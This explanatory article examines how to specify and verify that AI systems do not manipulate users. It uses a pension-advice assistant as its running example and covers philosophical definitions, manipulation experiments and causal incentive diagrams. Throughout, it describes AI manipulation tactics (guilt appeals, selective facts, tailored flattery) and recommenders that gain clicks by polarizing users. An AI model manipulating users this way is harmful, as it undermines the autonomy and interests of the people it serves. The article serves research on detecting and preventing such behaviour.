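# Non-manipulation and human autonomy as formal specifications for AI systems

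## What it would mean to specify non-manipulation

Non-manipulation requires that an AI system not influence its users by means that bypass or damage their judgement. It rests on the wider idea of human autonomy, a person's ability to form their own beliefs and aims and to act on them. AI developers, regulators and philosophers have all tried to put this requirement into words, and a smaller body of research tries to state it precisely enough to check whether a given system meets it.

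A specification is an exact condition that a system's behaviour, or its effects, must satisfy. Engineers write specifications for microchips, aircraft controllers and security software, and they have tools for proving that a design complies. Non-manipulation is harder to specify. Much of what matters happens in a person's mind, so a proof about it seems to need a formal account of how people think. Researchers also disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so they have no agreed definition to formalize.

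### An assistant for pension contributions

Suppose an employer gives its staff an AI assistant that advises them on how much of their pay to put into a pension. After asking it questions, a worker either enrols at some contribution rate or does not enrol. Besides answering, the assistant can set a default rate of 8 percent on the enrolment form. It can choose which facts to show, for instance the employer's matching payment but not the annual charge. It can add an emotional message about being poor at eighty. It also remembers the worker, so it can bring up in June a worry she mentioned in March. The company that operates the assistant earns a fee for every worker who enrols.

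All of this can be innocent. Many workers do well to enrol, every form has a default, even if it is an empty box, and no answer can contain every fact. But the operator's income depends on the worker's decision, and the assistant can influence that decision in several ways that have little to do with whether the pension suits her. A specification of non-manipulation has to separate the acceptable uses of these abilities from the unacceptable ones.

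### Specification, model and verifier

Formal methods is the field of proving properties of systems. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes its usual procedure. The engineer gives a program called a verifier a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to check. The verifier returns yes or no, and a "no" usually comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system in which the property fails.

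Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, adapt this procedure to AI with three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Their formal version starts from a policy π, the rule that fixes the system's next action given everything it has observed and done so far. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what the system observes next and the state that follows:

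m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S))

Here S is the set of states, A the set of actions and O the set of observations; Δ stands for probability distributions and P for sets of them. A modeller who does not know the right distribution can include several in the set. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system passes if the result lies in a permitted range.

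For the pension assistant, an action is a message or a default, and an observation is the worker's reply. The state includes her pay, her contribution rate, her beliefs about the charges, and how much she cares about money now relative to money later. The value ψ(π, m) might be the probability that she ends the conversation with a false belief about the charges, and the permitted range might be anything below 0.01. The user model is the part of m that describes how her beliefs, preferences and choices respond to what the system does.

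Verifying that an assistant does not manipulate someone requires a model of that person as well as the software. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, one can verify only how inputs relate to outputs, not how they relate to outcomes. "Whenever the assistant displays the matching payment, it displays the annual charge on the same screen" is an input-output property, which a tool could check against the software alone. "The assistant does not mislead the worker about the charge" also depends on the worker, because two workers can read the same screen and form different beliefs. Everitt, Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, class manipulation, deception and harm among the concepts that build on causality, since all of them concern how something influenced a person's actions, beliefs or well-being. A causal claim compares what happened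 with what would have happened otherwise, so evaluating one here requires predicting how the worker would have responded to messages she never received.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, a property that needs a very detailed world model because so many facts decide whether advice does harm. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to extract the system's beliefs, which is difficult for a black box. Defining non-manipulation in the same way ("the assistant never sends a message that it predicts will mislead") only moves the user model inside the assistant, where it is harder to inspect, and an assistant with a poor model of people would satisfy this specification while misleading them.

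Some properties are easier to specify than non-manipulation. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, note that it is quite easy to write a formal specification that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. Every term in that specification refers to something in the machine. In their scheme, AI finds the proofs, which take little computation to check (one proof checker is 300 lines of code), while humans remain in charge of writing the specifications, with help from AI. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 thesis of a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA, expects that as proof search grows, trust will come to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. She suggests several forms of specification, including an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, measured against what would have happened had the system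 done nothing. On paper, that form would suit the pension assistant well. However, the programme is focusing first on cybersecurity, which doesn't require a definition of a harmful change of mind.

In such a case, a proof guarantees the property only if the user model and the other stated assumptions are correct. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate how errors in the model weaken this guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a property proved relative to the model holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an error rate of 1 percent per message and a conversation of 50 messages, the bound is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, even though the proof contains no mistake. Establishing that a model of a person has an error rate of 1 percent is a separate problem.

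### Kinds of influence

Anyone writing a specification first needs to distinguish several related concepts. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses "persuasion" as an umbrella term for rational persuasion and manipulation.

- **Rational persuasion** works by giving a person relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It succeeds, in the account of Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, only if the evidence withstands the person's own scrutiny.
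- **Manipulation** works by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. This is the working definition of El-Sayed and colleagues, and it has rivals.
- **Deception** is the special case in which the influencer deliberately causes a false belief. Manipulation can do without it: in an example from Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, someone keeps another person off a plane by talking about recent crashes, all of which really happened.
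- **Coercion** cuts a person's acceptable options down to one. It leaves the capacity to decide intact, since the victim quite rationally takes the only option left. An employer who dismissed everyone outside the pension scheme would be coercing them.
- **Nudging** changes the setting of a choice without forbidding anything, as a default contribution does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in its 2026 revision, reports a lively debate over whether and when nudges manipulate.

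Real conversations mix rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the two are hard to separate in practice, and describe a fitness coach who cites sound health research but also shames the client about their body. The pension assistant could give the correct figure for the matching payment and also invent a deadline. A specification for whole conversations needs a rule for such mixtures, and the definitions alone do not supply one.

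### Process conditions and outcome conditions

A process condition, such as "the assistant never invents a deadline", concerns how the system influences people, regardless of the result. An outcome condition, such as "no worker ends up with a contribution she cannot afford", concerns what happens to people's beliefs, preferences, choices or welfare.

A system can meet a specification about process and fail one about outcomes, or the reverse. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine a case where good reasons convince a person to give a child a nutritious meal, but the child has an allergy the person couldn't have known about, so a sound process leads to a bad outcome. Conversely, a worker may ignore the invented deadline, or it may hurry her into a scheme that leaves her better off. The assistant has then manipulated her, or tried to, without harming her financially.

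Akbulut and colleagues measured both process and outcome in nine experiments with 10,101 participants, using Gemini 3 Pro. They call the process measure propensity (how often a system uses manipulative techniques) and the outcome measure efficacy (how far people's beliefs or behaviour change as a result). Their finance experiments resemble the pension case. Participants divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one, talked to a model with a hidden instruction to promote one of the two, and then divided the sum again. They switched to the promoted fund more often than participants who read one-sided information cards instead.

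The public-policy experiments show why the two measures need to be treated separately. When the researchers instructed the model to use manipulative techniques, 30.3 percent of its responses contained at least one, compared with 8.8 percent when they gave it only a hidden goal. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in how many participants changed their beliefs or acted on them. Counting manipulative phrases is therefore a poor substitute for measuring effects. The efficacy figures also have a weakness, since they include every change of mind, including those caused by good arguments.

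Process conditions appeal to someone who must approve a system before release, because that person can examine the system's behaviour but not yet its effects on the public. Akbulut and colleagues give this as a reason for including them. But some process conditions still need a user model. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative outputs partly by what they are *likely* to do to a person's decision-making, which is a prediction about the person. A tester who has the pension rules can find an invented deadline in a transcript, but to find a message that exploits the worker's biases, the tester has to know which biases she has and whether the message engages them.

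### Three candidate specifications

Most formal proposals belong to one of three families. Stated in words, and for the pension assistant, they come to the following.

**The system gains nothing by changing the user.** If the developer trains the assistant to maximize enrolments, and frightened workers enrol more readily, then frightening them raises the score. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) treat parts of the environment such as a person's preferences as "delicate state", meaning state that is hard to reward correctly and easy to deliberately influence in harmful ways. Their training objective counts only the effects of an action that do not run through the delicate state. In the pension case, it would score each message as if the worker's state of mind had developed as it would have under some default action.

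To apply this condition, one must know which parts of the worker's state count as delicate, through which causal routes the assistant's actions affect them, how they affect the score, and which default action to use. One also needs reason to think that accidental influence on her seldom does harm, because Farquhar and colleagues concede that a system trained this way may still systematically affect the delicate state as a side effect. The worker's decision to enrol in the pension depends heavily on what she believes, so an objective that ignored every effect through her beliefs would give the assistant almost no credit for explaining the pension well. The condition also does not bind the operator, who can write the frightening message and have the assistant deliver it.

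One possible specification is that the system does not shift the user's preferences away from a baseline, meaning what they would be without the system or if it took a default action. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies decision problems in which a person's standard of evaluation can change and the system can influence that change. In one example, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob never wants to see conspiracy material now, but he would always want to see it if the system changed him. It seems plain that his original preferences should decide. But the same mathematical structure can also describe a situation in which the influence looks desirable, so the mathematics alone may not settle which preferences should decide.

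The same doubt arises when a worker who preferred spending in March prefers saving by June. The assistant may have worn her down, or she may have understood compound interest for the first time. Applying the condition requires her preferences at both dates and an estimate of what they would have become without the assistant. That estimate requires choosing what would replace the assistant, which could be a leaflet, a human adviser or nothing. Someone must also decide how large a shift to tolerate, a value judgement that better measurement cannot settle.

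**The system does not bypass the user's reasoning.** This condition is closest to what people ordinarily object to in manipulation. It probably also demands the most of a user model, because the model must describe how the worker reaches a decision as well as which decision she reaches. The message about being poor at eighty may set off a fear that overrides her judgement, or it may make her consider a risk she had been neglecting. Telling these apart requires an account of how the message affects her and a standard for reasoning well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how easily such a standard becomes too lenient or too strict. If only subliminal messages and similar influences count as bypassing reason, nagging and guilt trips are acceptable, but if every non-rational influence counts, graphic warnings about smoking are manipulation.

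The three conditions can classify the same message differently, so choosing one means taking a position on what is wrong with manipulation. Say the worker mentioned in March that her father died poor, and in June the assistant brings him up next to the button for enrolling. If the operator wrote the rule for doing this by hand, and the assistant's training score never depended on her state of mind, the assistant gained nothing by changing it. If her wish to save would have grown just as much from talking to colleagues, her preferences have not left the baseline. But if she pressed the button that afternoon because the message raised a painful subject, it bypassed her reasoning.

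The first step in specifying non-manipulation is to choose a definition and test it on nudges, defaults and emotional appeals. The formal work is then to determine whether a system has an incentive to influence people, train that incentive away, limit changes in people's preferences, and state conditions on reasoning and autonomy. The specifier can then work out what is provable about the system alone, and build and validate a user model for the rest. The check must also cover months of use, because many small influences may add up. Randomized experiments provide evidence from real people, and the law sets its own tests. At every stage, it matters whether anyone can check for non-manipulation without a validated model of human cognition, and how far disagreement over what manipulation means limits the attempt to formalize it.

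## Choosing a definition and testing it on nudges, defaults and emotional appeals

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, including whether ordinary cases such as defaults and guilt trips count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts their accounts roughly into those that treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. It also covers some hybrids and the view that no definition is possible. Before a specification can use any of these definitions, someone has to restate it as a condition that a given message or default either meets or fails, and decide what evidence would show whether the condition is met.

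### Five accounts as testable conditions

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making". An influence is hidden when it defeats the reliable assumptions people make about why things around them are as they are. People don't have to know every psychological detail of how an influence affects them for it to count as open. A smoker who sees a diseased lung on a cigarette packet can guess that health officials want to scare her off smoking. If the alcohol lobby had secretly paid officials to put the picture there to move people from smoking to drinking, the same picture would be manipulative.

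To apply this to the pension assistant, a tester could ask workers why they think a message is there and roughly how it is meant to work, then compare their answers with the operator's real reasons. The influence is manipulative if workers get this wrong and the operator meant them to, since Susser and colleagues count only intended hiddenness. They also hold that manipulation must succeed, so proving a case takes evidence of the manipulator's intentions and of the target's beliefs and actions. They concede that this evidence may be impossible to obtain. They turn instead to manipulative practices, meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation, and anyone writing a specification would probably have to do the same.

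The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2016), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, counts a statement or action as manipulative when it fails to "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's ability to reflect and deliberate before they choose. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, groups him with Wilkinson, who writes on the ethics of nudging, as a defender of the view that manipulation bypasses rationality. Klenk finds this criterion both too wide and too narrow. A test of Sunstein's definition could check whether workers can give reasons for their choice, or whether they change it when asked to reconsider.

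The word "sufficiently" makes this definition hard to test. Susser and colleagues point out that how much an influencer should engage someone's deliberation is a question about values. Sunstein allows that hidden manipulation may be justified to save a kidnapping victim. They argue that if it is justified, it engaged the kidnapper's deliberation as much as it should have, so by Sunstein's own definition it was not manipulation. Putting a number on "sufficiently" would make the condition testable, but choosing that number would be a moral judgement.

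In 1996 Robert Noggle described manipulative action as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters most to the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. So a tester would ask whether the worker has a false belief about the annual charge, whether she is focusing on the employer's matching payment and neglecting everything else, and whether her fear of poverty is out of proportion to her actual risk. A short quiz can answer the first question, but the last requires an actuarial estimate of her risk and a judgment about how afraid she ought to be.

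Supporters of this account also disagree about whose standard applies. Suppose the operator sincerely but wrongly believes that its fund is the best on the market, and has the assistant say so. The worker ends up with a false belief, but if the influencer's standard applies, nobody has manipulated her, because the operator thinks the belief is true. Susser and colleagues reject the whole approach, using two examples about someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. In the first, friends openly parade martinis in front of her, which tempts her into a worse decision without manipulating her. In the second, friends manipulate her by secretly arranging for her to come across articles on the calories in alcohol, although she decides better as a result.

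Pressure is the easiest of these ideas to test on software. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, writing on informed consent in 1986, described a patient who is not convinced that he needs a drug but takes it because his doctor will be upset if he refuses. An influence counts as pressure if it makes refusing worse for the person but still leaves an acceptable alternative. A tester can count how many times the assistant asks again after a refusal, or how many screens it takes to decline. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most writers who discuss pressure regard it as one form of manipulation among several. A test for pressure may therefore be enough to show that an influence is manipulative, but it would miss the other forms.

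Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation need not be hidden. In one of his examples, taken from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his daughter that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She cancels the trip, even though she may see exactly what he is doing. Klenk also objects that if manipulation had to be hidden, a car salesman's trick would no longer be manipulation once the customer saw through it. It seems wrong that whether the trick counts as manipulation should depend on how alert the customer is.

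His own condition concerns only the influencer. M acts manipulatively towards S if and only if (a) M aims to get S to do, think or feel something by some method, and (b) M disregards whether that method reveals to S whatever reasons she has for it. The test is counterfactual: would the operator have used this message even if it revealed no reasons to the worker? If so, the message is manipulative. (In one passage about notifications in a meditation app, Klenk treats "no" as the incriminating answer. That contradicts his definition and is presumably a slip.)

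The later paper adapts the condition to machines by asking what function a message serves, so that nobody has to find an intention. Operators can automate the choice of message, for example with software that tries ten wordings of the enrolment message and keeps whichever enrols the most workers. The winning wording may be frightening even though nobody intended to hide anything or cause a false belief. This case is a problem for accounts that require an intention, but Klenk can say that the software picked the wording for its effect and not for the reasons it reveals. He admits that the condition may classify all generative AI as manipulative, and then it would not separate acceptable systems from unacceptable ones.

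### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues examine AI systems that manipulate people without their designers intending it. They find that the possible notions of manipulation depend on four concepts, and they review proposals for measuring each.

A system has an incentive to change a person if doing so would raise its training score, though it may not have learned to act on that incentive. It has intent if it acts as if it were pursuing the change, a definition that avoids attributing a mind to software. Its influence is covert if the person fails to notice something about it, which could be the message's purpose, how it works or the fact that a machine wrote it. Judging harm requires a standard of what is good for the person.

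The philosophical accounts combine these four differently. Susser and colleagues require covertness and intent but not harm. Klenk requires neither covertness nor harm, and his question about a message's function is close to a question about incentives. Barnhill's version of the faulty-states account includes something like harm, because she ties manipulation to shortfalls that are typically not in the person's interest.

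In the abstract posted with their preprint, Carroll and colleagues propose that a system manipulates when it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change someone, and does so intentionally and covertly. The published text adopts no definition. It concludes that without an agreed definition and reliable ways to measure manipulation, nobody can rule out that AI systems learn to manipulate people without their designers intending it, and that this justifies precautions. The dropped definition would have had large gaps. It would not cover an assistant that openly guilt-trips workers, because nothing is covert, or one that only recites a frightening message the operator wrote by hand.

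### Verdicts on six cases

Six cases show where the accounts part ways. Five involve the pension assistant, whose operator wants enrolments in every one of them:

- The enrolment form arrives with 8 percent already filled in and no explanation, and the worker is in the scheme unless she opts out.
- The same form carries a note: the operator chose the figure, earns a fee on enrolment, and knows that most people leave such boxes alone.
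- The assistant openly tells a mother that her children will have to support her if she does not save.
- It shows the employer's matching payment and leaves out the annual charge.
- Having learned from earlier chats that a worker is proud of her head for money, it tells her that someone as sharp as she is would enrol.

The sixth is the graphic warning on a cigarette packet. A "yes" means that the influence is manipulative on that account.

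| Case | Hidden influence | Bypassing reason | Faulty mental state | Pressure | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained default | Yes, if its purpose escapes her | Disputed | Only if she takes it for advice | No | Yes |
| Disclosed default | No | Probably not | No | No | Yes, unless the note is there to help her decide |
| Graphic smoking warning | No | Disputed | No, if the fear suits the risk | No | Depends why officials chose the picture |
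| Open guilt appeal | No | Probably | Yes, if the guilt is excessive | Yes | Yes |
| True but selective facts | Yes, if she cannot tell | Probably not | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tailored flattery | Yes, if she misses the tailoring | Probably | Yes | No | Yes |

Susser and colleagues state their own verdicts on the smoking warning and open guilt trips, and Klenk states his on guilt trips and on people who design defaults for others' good. Most of the remaining entries are inferences from the wording of each account, and defenders of these accounts could dispute several of them.

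The unexplained default is disputed because it works through inertia. On a literal reading of Sunstein's definition, it is manipulative, since it succeeds precisely when the worker doesn't deliberate, but he maintains that most nudges are not manipulative. Susser and colleagues agree with him about most nudges, but their reason is that people can see what the nudges are for. Klenk classes even well-meaning designers as manipulators if they choose a default because it works rather than because it shows people their reasons. He adds that manipulation in his sense is often permissible.

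Disclosure changes some of these verdicts. Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, sort nudges into four types by whether they engage reflective thinking or only automatic thinking, and whether people can see what the nudge is doing. A note on the form makes the default transparent, but the default may still act on automatic behaviour, because the worker can understand the note and still leave the 8 percent in place out of inertia. The influence is no longer hidden, but the operator may still not care whether she sees any reason to save.

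Organ donation illustrates how strong defaults can be. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be donors. Among those who had to opt in, 42 percent agreed to donate, compared with 82 percent of those who had to opt out and 79 percent of those who had to choose with no default. Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries and found that 12 percent of people counted as consenting in Germany, where donors had to opt in, and more than 99 percent in Austria, where objectors had to opt out.

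Compared with the group given no default, the opt-out rule changed the result by only 3 percentage points, while the more familiar opt-in rule changed it by 37, although people usually cite the study's figures to show the power of opting out. The size of an influence depends on the baseline used to measure it. On this evidence, anyone who objects to opt-out schemes because they exploit inertia has at least as much reason to object to opt-in schemes.

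The dispute over the smoking warning and the guilt appeal is about emotion. A definition that counts every non-rational influence as manipulation would condemn the warning. Widening "reason" to include fitting emotions avoids this, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that it brings back the original problem of deciding which emotional appeals are manipulative. On Noggle's account, the answer depends on whether the emotion suits the facts. Smoking is dangerous, so the warning's emotional appeal is fitting. A mother of three with no savings may have grounds for some guilt, but perhaps not for as much as the assistant induces.

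Susser and colleagues argue that a guilt trip isn't manipulation if the target knows what someone is doing to her. In their view, it is coercion if she can't resist, and persuasion by bad reasons if she can but doesn't. This position is consistent, but it excludes one of the most common examples of manipulation. It would also mean that an operator could make any guilt-tripping assistant compliant by having it announce what it is doing.

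The pattern reverses when the assistant presents only selected facts. Sunstein regards disclosing information as an appeal to people's powers of deliberation, and the worker may deliberate carefully about the matching payment. But she is deliberating about the wrong thing, which is a fault of attention on Noggle's account, and Susser and colleagues point out that true statements can also be used to control a decision. A tester who checked each of the assistant's sentences for accuracy would find nothing wrong.

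The four accounts other than pressure more or less agree only on tailored flattery. Even that agreement is fragile, because the influence is no longer hidden if the worker notices that the assistant compliments everyone on whatever they are proud of.

### What the disagreement does to a specification

Let Dᵢ(x) = 1 if account i counts an influence x as manipulative, and 0 otherwise. A cautious specifier might permit x only if Dᵢ(x) = 0 for every i, which bans anything that at least one account counts as manipulative. Klenk reports that Kenton and colleagues, in a 2021 discussion of language models, moved in this direction with a definition covering bypassed rationality, trickery and pressure, because they considered a broader definition safer. They acknowledged that it might be too broad.

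The cautious rule excludes the unexplained default in the table and may exclude the disclosed one as well, but a form has to assign some outcome to workers who don't choose. The New Republic, in a review of Sunstein's work, suggests forcing people to choose when a decision is weighty, and the operator could leave the box blank and refuse to continue until the worker fills it in. The form would still need to list its options in some order, and the employer would still need a rule for workers who never open it. Drawing the default by lottery would remove any aim to influence, which would satisfy Klenk's definition and that of Susser and colleagues. But workers would still get the drawn figure without deliberating, so a strict reading of Sunstein's condition would exclude it. The figure would also suit fewer of them than one chosen with care.

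The fact that defaults can't be avoided doesn't justify exempting all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia has a good example. Jones is on a subway train so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He uses this to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late for his interview. This bump isn't excused because some bumping was inevitable. Similarly, exempting every default would exempt an operator who set the figure at 8 percent because that maximized its fee.

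The cautious rule has another drawback. Nys and Engelen argue in *Judging Nudging* (2017) that even a manipulative nudge can be justified, for instance when it preserves a person's autonomy. Someone who accepts this, or Klenk's morally neutral definition, will not want a system to avoid everything that counts as manipulation.

The opposite rule bans x only if Dᵢ(x) = 1 for every i. It bans none of the six cases, because only the guilt appeal involves pressure and it is not hidden. If we leave out the pressure account because its defenders never meant it to cover everything, the rule bans only tailored flattery. Workers would still face hidden defaults, guilt trips and missing charges. A majority vote among the accounts does no better, since the result depends on how one counts them. The Stanford Encyclopedia classifies hidden influence under bypassing reason, and merging those two accounts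 would change the vote.

Voting also obscures the different information a verifier needs to check each condition. For the hidden-influence condition, the verifier needs to know what the worker understands about the message. For Sunstein's, the verifier needs to know how she reached her decision, and for Noggle's, the facts about pensions and a standard for emotions. The verifier can mostly assess pressure from the interface. Klenk's condition requires a record of how a person or training process selected the message. The choice of definition therefore determines what the formal model must contain, including how much of a human mind it must describe. Klenk's condition appears to require the least description of a mind, but it still requires some, because whether a message reveals reasons depends partly on who reads it.

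### Stipulation, degrees and users' judgements

One reply is to stop looking for the correct definition and adopt a workable one for each domain, as statutes do. Sunstein now takes roughly this position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he doubts in his 2025 book that a precise definition can capture the ordinary concept, but holds that an approximate one is enough to define a legal right against some forms of manipulation. Barnhill suggests identifying the feature that prompts the complaint and asking whether influence with that feature is a problem. There is also a case for letting standards vary by domain, since Susser and colleagues think people may tolerate more interference when they shop than when they vote.

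For pension advice, a stipulation might require the assistant to show the annual charge wherever it shows the matching payment, to explain every default and to accept a refusal the first time. These rules can be checked without a model of the worker. However, a proof that the assistant follows them proves only that, and an operator who advertises it as a proof of non-manipulation is overstating it.

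The chosen definition of manipulation also affects how the product is designed. Klenk compares definitions to searchlights, which bring some things into view and leave others in the dark. If manipulation means hidden influence, the natural remedy is a disclaimer, and users have to spot problems themselves. If it means indifference to reasons, the operator has to change how it selects messages. An operator free to choose the definition will probably prefer the one that calls for a disclaimer, which suggests that someone else should choose it.

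Another reply treats manipulation as a matter of degree. Shlomo Cohen's 2025 book, which the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses at length, argues that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions exists. Influences resemble clear cases of manipulation to a greater or lesser extent, depending on features such as whether they exploit psychological vulnerabilities, how transparent they are and whether they have effects the person does not want. Formally, one could score each feature fⱼ and add them up with weights:

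M(x) = w₁f₁(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x)

A specification would then require M(x) to stay below some threshold. People who disagree about what manipulation is would also disagree about the weights and the threshold. For example, a follower of Susser and colleagues would put nearly all the weight on transparency. On Cohen's view, a high score doesn't show that anything is wrong, because manipulation is not typically bad and much of it eases social life.

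Treating manipulation as a matter of degree does help with comparisons, however. If one version of the assistant scores no worse than another on every feature and better on at least one, it is less manipulative under any positive weights. A developer could therefore show that a new release improves on the last one without agreement on how much manipulation is too much. But if the new release is more transparent and also exploits a vulnerability more effectively, the developer can't rank the two until someone sets the weights.

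The remaining option is to let users decide what counts as manipulation. Developers already fine-tune language models on people's ratings, and they could ask people to rate outputs as more or less manipulative. Klenk raises several doubts. Users have a questionable record of noticing manipulation, and in the few studies of how ordinary people apply the word, their judgements vary by context and sometimes differ strikingly from philosophers' definitions. Ratings of single messages have a further weakness, because the same words can be innocent or manipulative. A rater who sees only "You promised to give it to me!" cannot know whether it is part of a guilt trip or a plain reminder.

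Users might instead consent to being influenced. A worker who knows she puts things off could ask the assistant to nag her until she enrols, and many people would see nothing wrong with that. Klenk leaves open whether consent makes manipulation permissible. He also describes a case in which an AI system changes people's views of what manipulation is, until they regard hidden influence and induced mistakes as legitimate persuasion. They would then rate the system favourably because it had manipulated them, which counts against relying on users' opinions alone.

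## Finding an incentive to influence people with causal influence diagrams

A specifier who cannot rely on users to notice manipulation can check whether the system would score higher on its training objective by changing people. A causal influence diagram helps with this by graphing an agent's decisions, the variables they affect and the utility that the developer trains the agent to maximize. Influence diagrams were first used to help people make hard decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses them to predict what a system will do once training has made it good at its objective.

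### Drawing the diagram

Squares stand for decisions, circles for chance variables and diamonds for utility. A solid arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second. A dashed arrow from a variable to a decision means the system can observe that variable before it chooses. Arrows may not form a loop, so anything that changes over time needs a separate node for each date. The worker's fear of poverty, for example, needs one node for March and another for June.

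For the pension assistant, the decision is which message to send. The message affects the worker's fear of poverty and her beliefs about the scheme, and both affect whether she enrols. Enrolment determines the operator's fee, which is the utility. The worker's pay also affects enrolment, and if the assistant can see her pay, a dashed arrow runs from pay to message.

Each node except the decision then needs a structural function, a rule that sets the node's value from the nodes with arrows into it and a random term for whatever the modeller has left out. The function for enrolment might give a calm worker a 0.3 probability of enrolling and a frightened worker 0.5. The decision has no function until training supplies a policy. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the graph, which has only nodes and arrows, from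 the model, which adds the numbers. A modeller may be fairly sure of the graph but have almost no idea of the numbers.

### The definition and the path criterion

An agent can use a variable as a tool only if the agent's decision can change the variable and the variable affects the agent's utility. In a content recommender, the opinions a user held before opening the app affect what she clicks, but no post can change those earlier opinions. Her opinions after reading the posts meet both conditions.

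Everitt and colleagues combine the two requirements in one definition. Suppose the agent follows an optimal policy, but the variable X takes the value it would have had under some other decision d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, such a swap changes expected utility:

E[ U(X_d) | c ] ≠ E[ U | c ]

Here c is what the agent observes before deciding, and X_d is the value X would take if the agent chose d. U(X_d) is the total utility when one sets X to that value and leaves the agent's actual decision unchanged. The definition ignores side effects. If the assistant's messages make workers anxious, but anxiety doesn't affect enrolment or anything else in the score, the assistant has no incentive to influence anxiety, however anxious the workers become.

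Checking the inequality requires a full model with numbers. Everitt and colleagues also prove a criterion that needs only the graph. A graph with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. A graph "admits" an incentive if at least one model on that graph has it.

The criterion is therefore much more informative when no path leads from the decision through X to utility. Without such a path, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect utility. The swap then makes no difference, whatever the numbers are, so no model on the graph has the incentive. When a path does exist, some choice of numbers produces the incentive, but the numbers that describe the actual system may not.

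This affects whether anyone can check for non-manipulation without a validated model of human cognition. To rule out an incentive to influence the worker's fear, the specifier has to show that either the link from the messages to her fear or the link from her fear to the training score is missing. Saying that the messages have no effect on her fear would be a claim about her psychology, and probably a false one. Whether her fear affects the training score depends on how the developer computes the score, which an engineer can verify by reading the code and tracing where the data come from. Everitt and colleagues note that many causal relationships follow directly from such design choices.

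### A recommender with two rounds

Suppose a recommender shows a user one post in each of two rounds, and its utility is the total number of clicks. The recommender chooses the first post and a fixed rule chooses the second, so there is only one decision. The first post affects first-round clicks directly, but it affects second-round clicks only by changing the user's opinion.

| First post | Expected clicks now | Opinion afterwards | Expected clicks next round | Total |
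|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.5 | Moderate | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Polarizing | 0.4 | Polarized | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The graph has a path from post to opinion to second-round clicks, so it admits an incentive on opinion. We apply the definition to check whether this model has one. The only optimal policy is to show the polarizing post, which gets 1.2 expected clicks. If we keep that post but give the user the opinion she would have had after the neutral one, she clicks with probability 0.4 in the first round and 0.5 in the second, for a total of 0.9 expected clicks. Since 0.9 differs from 1.2, the incentive exists, and 0.3 of the recommender's 1.2 expected clicks come from changing her opinion.

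With different click rates, the incentive can disappear even though the path remains in the graph. If polarized users also clicked at a rate of 0.5 in the second round, the neutral post would win by 1.0 to 0.9, and swapping opinions would change nothing.

At a rate of 0.55, the neutral post still earns more than the polarizing one, 1.0 against 0.95, so an optimal recommender polarizes nobody. But a neutral post combined with a polarized opinion would earn 1.05, so the inequality holds and there is an incentive under the definition. The same is true if polarized users click less, for example at a rate of 0.3, even though the recommender then does best by leaving opinion alone. An instrumental control incentive on opinion therefore means that opinion is worth controlling, but not that the best policy changes it, or in which direction.

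In this example, an optimal recommender would show the polarizing post only if polarized users click at a rate above 0.6. To find out whether it would polarize people, a developer would have to measure that rate, which is part of a user model. An error of a few hundredths in the estimate could reverse the answer.

### Incentives in simulated recommenders

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies what happens when a learner could gain by changing its users but its training keeps it from learning to do so. It calls an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* if a learner with enough capacity and experience would learn the behaviour, and *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way.

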